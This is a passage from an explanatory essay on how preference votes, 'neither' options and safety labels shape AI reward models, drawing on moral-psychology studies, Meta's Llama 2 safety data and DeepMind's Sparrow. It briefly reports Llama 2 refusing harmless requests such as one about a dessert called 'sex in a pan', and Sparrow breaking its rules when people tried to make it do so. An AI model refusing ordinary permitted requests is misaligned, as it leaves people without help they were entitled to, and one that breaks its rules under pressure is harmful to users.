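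| Author not in the wrong | 8.9% | 54.4% |

The remaining 2.1% asked for more information. Altogether, 13.7% of replies blamed both sides or neither, which a forced choice between the two people would have ruled out. A single tie option would have combined these two opposite judgments and hidden the fact that "nobody" was nearly twice as common as "everybody". The true share for "nobody" may be slightly higher, because the software that extracted the labels missed about 14% of "nobody" replies in a check, compared with 6% of replies that blamed the other person.

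The other part of *Scruples* uses forced choice. Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the stories, randomly matched them into 10,000 pairs, and had at least five crowd workers say which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers said that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

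Those votes are unanimous, but they don't show that anyone thought asking for quiet was wrong. The workers may have found both actions harmless and chosen the one that could annoy somebody. In another pair, one action was ordering more food than everyone else when someone else was paying, and the other was threatening a person who was harassing you at a poker table. All five workers thought the first was less ethical. They may have disapproved of both, but the dataset records this result the same way as the earlier one.

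Close votes are even harder to interpret. When a man asked the forum whether he was wrong to keep quiet about a friend's affair, seven users blamed him and eight blamed the other side. None of the 15 chose "everybody" or "nobody", though they could have, so the disagreement seems real. Crowd workers, who had to pick one, split three to two over whether it was less ethical to make a roommate pay for eating your food or to be hurt by a friend's abortion. They might have disagreed just as strongly, or seen little wrong with either and picked almost at random. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that in these pairs "often neither is clearly worse".

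Researchers could use the dataset to measure part of this loss. The paired actions come from the labelled stories, so researchers could count how often a forced choice was between two actions that the forum had mostly excused, or two that it had mostly condemned. The comparison would be imperfect because the forum read the whole story and the crowd workers read only a phrase.

### Judging each action on its own

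Another way to avoid a forced choice is to ask about one action at a time. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) did this with the runaway trolley, the standard version of the train dilemma. They asked some people whether it was morally acceptable to switch the trolley to the other track and others whether it was morally required. They put each question to about 50 people at a time, and the table gives two figures for questions they asked twice.

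| Main track | Side track | Question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 70%, 72% |
| Five people | One person | Is switching required? | 36%, 36% |
| Five people | Nobody | Is switching required? | 92% |
| One person | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 28%, 22% |
| One painting | One painting | Is switching acceptable? | 60% |

On average, 71% of people found switching acceptable and 36% found it required. Assuming that everyone who found it required also found it acceptable, about 35% found it acceptable but not required, which means they thought not switching was acceptable too. Because the samples are small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%.

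A forced choice between switching and not switching would have hidden this group. The 92% in the third row shows that people weren't simply reluctant to call anything required.

The last two rows suggest that the preference for inaction in Paulo and colleagues' study is partly moral. People were far less willing to redirect a trolley from one person to another than from one painting to another, although switching gains nothing in either case.

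Sheskin and Baumard gave the two questions to different people because answering one can affect the answer to the next, so they could not count how many people held each combination of views. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, asked the same people both questions. They called the view that the sacrifice is permissible but not required "moral minimalism".

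Moral minimalists did slightly better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies. People who thought the sacrifice was required did no better than others. This suggests that "both are permissible" is not mainly an answer for people who don't want to think.

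Royzman and colleagues argue that reflective people notice more of the considerations on each side. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, add the explanation that reflective people are more lenient in general. They tested this with minor offences that left little room for nuance, such as jaywalking. People who scored higher on the reflection test judged these less harshly too, although the correlation was only 0.21 even among those who were already familiar with at most one of the test's puzzles.

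On this account, "both are permissible" is an honest judgment, but it depends on both the dilemma and the person's threshold for acceptability. The three scholars in the Islamic ethics study probably also had different thresholds, since they rejected both responses at very different rates.

There is less evidence on how often people think both choices are wrong. Studies of the trolley problem usually ask only whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. Someone who says no may think that letting the five die is fine, or that it is also wrong but less so. To distinguish these views, researchers would also need to ask whether refusing to act is permissible.

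### Language models with a way out

Recent tests also offer language models a third option, and one result closely resembles Bigman and Gray's. An earlier study had used forced choices to conclude that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one nationality, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. With the midpoint available, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally.

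Neutral answers can be very common. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models chose one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some models answered "depends" most of the time. That is a reasonable answer to many moral questions, but it isn't the same as indifference. The study excluded both answers when ranking each model's values because too many ties would have made the rankings unusable.

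However, a neutral answer doesn't show that a model has no preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "skip" option to tests for social bias. When models did answer, their preferences rarely differed by more than five percentage points from the forced-choice results. Models that skipped more often were not reliably less biased. A model may have learned in training that declining is the safe answer to a question about race or gender.

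These findings are consistent with each other if offering a third answer changes how often a model takes a side but not which side it takes. Schuman and Presser found much the same when they added a middle option to surveys of people.

### A hidden judgment or a way out?

There is strong evidence that people hold an egalitarian view on gender. In Bigman and Gray's last study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. There was no neutral option, and 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

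The result doesn't show whether people think age should count, because they had to accept or reject all the personal features together. A participant who wanted to save children but thought it absurd to favour the rich might have chosen the car that treated everyone equally.

People may also choose equality to avoid looking prejudiced, even if they don't mind making hard decisions. Then the reworded answers and the choice of cars would both overstate support for equality. Researchers could check this with a list experiment. They would give everyone the same few statements about driverless cars, add "the car should save women before men" for a random half, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates support for the extra statement without revealing anyone's answer.

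The best way to learn why someone chose the third answer would be to ask her afterwards about each option separately. Someone who chose equality out of conviction should say that it would be wrong to program the car to favour either women or men. Someone who was avoiding the question is more likely to be unsure, or to object to only one of the policies. The questions should be in random order, since earlier answers can influence later ones.

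A few easy cases would also help. Someone who answers "treat equally" even when the car could save everyone by braking is probably using that answer to get through the survey. Researchers could also ask for a one-sentence reason after some of the third answers and see whether people then choose those answers less often. People with a real objection should usually be willing to explain it, whereas the extra work would put off those who wanted to avoid effort.

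*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people chose between the two original options in a dilemma, while others could also choose a compromise or an option that reframed the problem. Choosing the compromise is harder to call an evasion, because the person rejects both original options but still commits to a course of action. The two groups had only 31 people in total, too few to measure the share choosing each option with much precision.

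Developers could use the same checks on raters. If a rater clicks "neither" for the two plans to harass the neighbour, the interface could later show her each plan alone and ask whether an assistant should ever send it. If she says no both times, she clicked "neither" because she found both plans unacceptable. If she says the vague plan would be fine, she may have clicked "neither" for another reason, such as wanting to move on to the next task.

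## Whether the votes reveal moral acceptability

The outside-option model gave the vague harassment plan a score of −1. A developer might take the minus sign to mean that the plan is morally unacceptable. That follows only if five things are true:

1. The votes fix a zero point on the score scale.
2. The zero means the same for every request.
3. Raters reject responses on moral grounds.
4. Raters draw the line in the same place.
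5. A response that a rater picks is one she finds acceptable.

The votes set a zero point for the scores if the developer counts "neither" as an option in every comparison, as Rho and Lee do, and keeps all the votes. But a response scores 0 if half the raters would accept it when they see it on its own, so one that 45% of raters would reject scores 0.2 and passes. Rho and Lee describe the sign of a score as the average preference of a population of raters. This threshold is probably good enough for a soup recipe, but 45% is a large share of raters to reject a plan that might hurt someone.

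### A different bar for each request

Rho and Lee let the rejection threshold vary from prompt to prompt, so a score measures only the difference between a response's underlying score *s* and the threshold *c* for its request.

Suppose an answer to a medical question has an underlying score *s* of 3 and raters demand a score *c* of 4, while a limerick has an *s* of 1 and a *c* of 0. Subtracting *c* from *s* gives −1 for the medical answer and 1 for the limerick, although the raters think more highly of the medical answer. Adding the same number to *s* and *c* changes no vote, so the votes still determine the underlying scores only up to a shift.

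A standard should often depend on context, since a joke that suits a birthday party may be cruel at a funeral. But it is a problem if the request itself lowers the standard. A rater who has read many requests for help with revenge may start to ask whether a plan is tolerable for someone who wants revenge. If her threshold falls by 2 on such requests, the vague plan rises from −1 to 1, even though she thinks no better of harassment than before.

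A developer can't tell from the votes that this has happened, but could look for it by putting the same nasty paragraph into answers to several requests and comparing how often raters reject them.

### Rejected for what?

A reward model would learn little about morality from Nvidia's "neither" votes, because Wang and colleagues defined that option by usefulness and filtered out harmful tasks.

The three scholars in the Islamic ethics study did judge by an ethical standard, but their instructions ranked factual correctness first and consistency with the ethical framework second, followed by four other criteria, the last of which was overall usefulness. Invented quotations and statistics counted as critical errors. Sencar and colleagues also list responses that fell short because they were too noncommittal or refused a question the framework could answer. The scholars could therefore vote "Both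 Fail" because two responses were too cautious, which is nearly the opposite of the fault in the harassment plans. The grounds for failing a response also overlap, since inventing a quotation from a real scholar is both a factual error and a kind of dishonesty.

Sparrow provides some evidence that general disapproval is not enough to make an assistant follow rules. Its preference model learned partly from votes that marked all the responses as bad. When Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on that model's scores alone, raters liked its responses much more but could also get it to break the rules more often. Adding a second reward, from a model trained on separate questions about each rule, reduced the violations.

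This suggests that the reward model learned little about threats, insults or stereotypes from "all of these are bad" votes. It isn't a clean test of the zero, though, because the researchers had removed the zero before training the assistant.

### Three scholars, three zeros

The strictest of the three scholars rejected both responses in 32.0% of pairs, and the second strictest did so in 6.0%. We can use the outside-option model to convert these rates into a distance between the two scholars' thresholds. The odds of accepting at least one response are 68 to 32 for the strictest scholar and 94 to 6 for the second strictest. The natural logarithms of those odds are 0.75 and 2.75, so every response scores 2 points lower on the strictest scholar's scale, which is twice the 1-point gap between the vague and the detailed harassment plans.

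The first scholar was also consistently strict, rejecting 31.3% and 29.3% of pairs in the study's other two comparisons, while the second rejected 14.2% and 0.7%.

Two of the comparisons used the same baseline responses, each against a different trained model. Sencar and colleagues checked whether a scholar who had rejected both responses to a question in one comparison did so again in the other. Their percentages work out to 38 of 47 questions for the first scholar, 1 of 21 for the second and 2 of 16 for the third. The first scholar seems to have thought that none of the models could answer certain questions acceptably. The other two usually stopped rejecting both responses when one was better.

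Asking raters directly whether a response is acceptable would not make these scholars agree. But a developer can estimate a separate threshold of acceptability for each rater. The reward model could then predict what share of raters would accept a response. The developer would still have to decide what share is enough, which is also a moral decision and can't be derived from the votes.

If every rater accepts a response, the developer learns that these raters accept it, but not that it is morally acceptable, since people have agreed before on things that were wrong.

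### What a win leaves open

An ideal rater would never prefer an unacceptable response to an acceptable one, and would click "neither" exactly when both are unacceptable. The table, which omits ties, compares her votes with those a real rater might cast.

| True state | Ideal rater, forced choice | Ideal rater, "neither" available | Real rater, "neither" available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | A or B | A or B | A, B or "neither" |
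| Only A acceptable | A | A | Usually A |
| Only B acceptable | B | B | Usually B |
| Neither acceptable | A or B | "Neither" | A, B or "neither" |

The new button makes an ideal rater's votes more informative. A vote for "neither" identifies the last state, and a win for A shows that A is acceptable. But a win for A doesn't show whether B is acceptable, because she votes for A when only A is acceptable and also when both are and she prefers A. Adding a tie button that meant "both good" would identify pairs in the first row only when she had no preference.

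Rho and Lee face this problem when they turn votes into labels to test a reward model. They label a response acceptable if the rater chose it, and they label all the responses unacceptable if the rater rejected every one. They don't label a response that lost to another.

During training, though, the losing response does get a score, which can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a decent, plain letter to the neighbour with a copy that has one useful sentence added. The improved letter gets 950 votes, the plain one gets 10, and 40 raters reject both. The plain letter's score is log(10/40), or −1.4, which is below the vague harassment plan's −1. The formula treats the near-unanimous preference for the improved letter as a large difference in quality. Comparing the plain letter with other responses would help, but the votes on this pair would look the same if the 10-vote response were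 a threat.

Real raters' votes are even harder to interpret than the table suggests. A rater who finds the vague plan appalling may still pick it as the lesser evil, to vote against the detailed one. If the instructions put helpfulness first, a rater may even prefer an unacceptable response to an acceptable one.

People sometimes click "neither" when both options are fine. Dhar (1997) traced such choices partly to uncertainty about which option is better, and argued that changing the task can make them more or less common, even when the options stay the same. Raters could therefore reject two excellent responses because they couldn't decide between them.

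Adding a "neither" button may also change how raters vote when they do pick a response. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option affects people's choices even if nobody selects it. A plausible reason is that people start to consider whether each option is good enough as well as which is better. If raters do the same, the button might make a vote for a response somewhat more informative about whether that response is acceptable, though a single vote wouldn't show this.

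### Asking about safety directly

For its safety data, Meta asked raters to choose between two responses and also collected a label for whether each response was safe. In 18% of pairs the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. These are three of the four states in the table.

The fourth is missing because Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. They reasoned that people would also prefer safer responses, but the excluded pairs would have been the best evidence of how often people don't.

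Suppose Meta had offered a "neither" button instead, and raters had used it for exactly the pairs where both responses were unsafe. The other 65% of pairs would have had a winner, but the votes would not have shown which of the losing responses were unsafe (28%) and which were safe (72%). We could then say only that between 35% and 67.5% of all the responses were unsafe, whereas the label lets us work out that the figure was 44%.

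Meta then trained a safety reward model with and without an extra loss that taught it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

| Result on Meta's safety test set | Without the safety loss | With the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, safe response preferred to unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
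| Unsafe responses that scored below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The reward model's accuracy on pairs rose by only 0.8 points, but it caught far more unsafe responses. Accuracy on pairs depends only on which of two scores is higher, while the last row depends on whether each score is above or below zero. A developer who tested reward models only on pairs might have concluded that the label wasn't worth collecting.

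The last row needs careful reading because a developer could raise it to 100% by subtracting a large number from every score. This would also push every safe response below zero, and the comparison doesn't report how often safe responses score below zero.

Another figure suggests that the scores do separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Meta converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1, with the original zero at 0.5, and chose a stricter cut-off of 0.15 for filtering. At that cut-off, 89% of the responses the model flagged were unsafe, and it flagged 55% of all unsafe responses. If 44 of every 100 test responses were unsafe, as in the data as a whole, the model caught 24 of them, missed 20, and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 56 safe ones.

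Meta used this cut-off when it trained the assistant. If the safety model scored a response below 0.15, or the prompt might lead to an unsafe answer, the safety model's score was used as the reward. Otherwise, the reward came from a separate helpfulness model. A fixed cut-off requires scores that are meaningful on their own, and it is hard to see how Meta could have picked 0.15 without the safety labels.

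A safety label is still narrower than a moral judgment. Training on more safety data made Llama 2 more likely to refuse harmless requests that contained sensitive words, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Such a refusal is safe, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Advice that leads a user to treat a friend badly could also be safe by Meta's standard.

A developer can also turn separate judgments into comparisons. Sencar and colleagues paired responses that their experts had labelled unacceptable with acceptable or expert-written ones, and obtained 5,386 preference pairs without asking anyone to compare two responses. A developer who had only the pairs could not recover the labels.

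### When pairwise scores track ratings anyway

Touvron and colleagues at Meta found evidence that reward models trained on comparisons can still measure absolute quality. They had three raters score individual responses on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores tracked those ratings well for both helpfulness and safety. They concluded that they could use the scores to judge single responses, even though the models were trained with a ranking loss.

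The helpfulness result is more informative, because the safety model was also trained on the safety labels. But the safety model trained without those labels still scored 73.0% of unsafe responses below zero, which suggests that it learned something similar from the comparisons.

This probably happens, even though the loss allows a different shift for every request, because one network scores everything. The network could add 5 points to all responses about neighbours, but doing so would not lower the loss on any vote. If threats lose to civil answers on thousands of other requests, the network will probably give threats low scores here too. The equal and opposite gradients also tend to keep the average score near where it started.

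So although the ranking loss permits arbitrary shifts, training may not produce them. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know roughly which responses are good. Zhao recommends checking a reward model's calibration and its effect on the assistant's behaviour, as well as its accuracy on pairs. Meta's comparison with the seven-point ratings is one such check.

Meta's finding that the scores were calibrated doesn't mean that the votes themselves show which responses are morally acceptable. Meta learned this only by asking people for absolute ratings. Even if the scores tracked those ratings perfectly, someone would still have to decide which of the seven points is the lowest acceptable one. The ratings also measured the quality of answers, so a rater thinking about helpfulness could give a detailed harassment plan a high rating.

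The scores are also likely to track acceptability least well where it matters most, on kinds of request where nearly all the responses are unacceptable. The winners among those responses gain points for being the least bad, and the network can give them low scores only if they resemble responses that lost elsewhere. That is more likely for a threat, which resembles other threats, than for a vague suggestion to be unfriendly until the neighbour takes the hint, which resembles much ordinary advice.

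### Asking again after the choice

Market researchers have a similar problem with conjoint surveys, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and many of which include a "none" option. In *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) pointed out that someone who answers "none" doesn't reveal which product she liked better. Their remedy, called dual response, is to have her first pick the best product without a "none" option, then choose again with "none" available.

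A rater of AI responses could do much the same. She picks the better of the two plans and then answers a second question, such as "Would it be acceptable for an assistant to send this?" If she picks the vague plan and says no, the loss could be

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{vague}} - r_{\text{detailed}}) - \log\sigma(-r_{\text{vague}})$$

If she says yes, the last term becomes −log σ(*r*_vague). If the vague plan scores 2 and the detailed one 1, her choice alone would raise the vague plan's score and lower the detailed plan's, each with a gradient of 0.27. Her "no" lowers the vague plan's score with a gradient of 0.88. Together, her choice and her "no" lower the vague plan's score with a gradient of 0.61 and the detailed plan's with a gradient of 0.27, and the developer still knows which plan she thought worse.

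If raters are also asked whether the response they chose is acceptable, they can pick the lesser evil without endorsing it. But the developer still doesn't learn whether the losing response is acceptable. If both letters are acceptable, or only the first is, a rater who prefers the first gives the same two answers, choosing it and calling it acceptable. To separate all four states in the table, the developer has to ask about each response.

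The evidence for dual response comes from shopping. *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and colleagues) found that people chose what they liked in the first question and considered their budget only in the second. A talk on this work, *A Comparison of Alternative Price Specifications in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and Brazell, 2026), reports that the format made the estimates 30% more efficient and corrected prices that had come out too high in simulated markets.

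No published study seems to have tested the format on moral judgments of AI responses. If raters behave like shoppers, they may pick the more helpful response first and consider whether it is morally acceptable only when they reach the second question, which would be a good reason to include that question. A single score per response, as in the formula above, would then have to represent both helpfulness and moral acceptability. A developer would do better to train one reward model on the choices and another on the acceptability answers, much as Meta did for helpfulness and safety.

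The second answer also reflects things other than acceptability. Sawtooth Software, which makes the survey-building program *Lighthouse Studio*, advises in its manual that the share of "none" answers in such surveys be read as a relative figure, useful for comparing groups or individuals. The company warns that when a survey shows only some of a product's features at a time, the appeal of "none" varies a lot with how many features appear. The length of an AI response might have a similar effect.

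Raters may also call the vague plan acceptable to justify having just picked it. Sparrow's raters answered questions about each response, such as whether it was plausible, before they chose the best. That order avoids the problem, but the questions could influence the choice. A developer could ask a random half of raters about acceptability first and see whether their answers differ from the other half's.

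### A fixed response to beat

A developer could have raters compare a response with a reference response whose score is fixed at 0, instead of asking them whether the response is acceptable. If 73% of raters prefer a letter to the reference, the letter scores 1. Raters only make comparisons, so nobody has to guess what "neither" means.

The meaning of a score then depends on the reference response. Suppose it is a polite refusal. On the neighbour request, raters who judge by harm might prefer the refusal to the vague plan by three to one, which gives the plan a score of −1.1. On a request for soup, a recipe with far too much salt might beat the refusal by nine to one and score 2.2. Beating a refusal is a sensible test when refusing is the right thing to do, but almost any recipe would pass it on the soup request.

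The reference should therefore be a barely acceptable response to the same request, and someone has to judge which response that is, because the comparisons can't establish it. If the reference is 1 point better than the minimum, every other response to that request scores 1 point too low. A fixed reference could still save work if a panel chooses it carefully and raters then compare hundreds of responses with it, since only the reference needs an absolute judgment.

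Glaese and colleagues measured progress in a similar way, comparing each version of Sparrow with the same two baseline systems so that win rates were comparable across versions. A high win rate showed that a version usually beat those two systems, which might themselves have been poor.

The main drawback is that raters have to read a third text in each comparison. Sencar and colleagues found that showing their experts more than three responses at once, many of them long, made the work noticeably harder.

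### Giving a reason

The most direct way to find out whether raters reject both responses for moral reasons is to ask them. Wang and colleagues required a written reason of 10 to 50 words for every vote, but they discarded the comparisons with "neither" votes, so they did not use the reasons for those votes in training.

A short menu of reasons would be easier to use in training than free text. After clicking "neither", a rater could mark each response as wrong or useless, harmful or unethical, or impossible to judge, and could choose more than one. Only the harmful or unethical marks would count as moral rejections. But people may give the reason that is easiest to defend, and a rater who dislikes a cruel joke may say that it didn't follow the instructions. A developer could check for this by including some responses that are accurate but cruel and others that are kind but wrong, and seeing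 whether raters choose the matching reasons.

Sparrow's designers went further by asking raters about one named rule at a time. The final version broke the rule in only 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. But Sparrow did not become more resistant on some of the most sensitive rules, which covered stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that one cause was a shortage of data. Raters have to read distressing material to reject it, and the researchers had limited how much of it raters saw.

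All of these designs take time that raters could spend on new prompts. Meta chose simple comparisons mainly to cover as wide a range of prompts as possible. A developer could compromise by collecting ordinary votes on every pair and, for a random tenth of the pairs, also asking whether each response is acceptable. For one type of request, 400 such answers would be enough to estimate the share of acceptable responses to within about 5 percentage points. The developer would have to select the tenth before seeing any votes, because choosing pairs based on the votes would bias the estimate.
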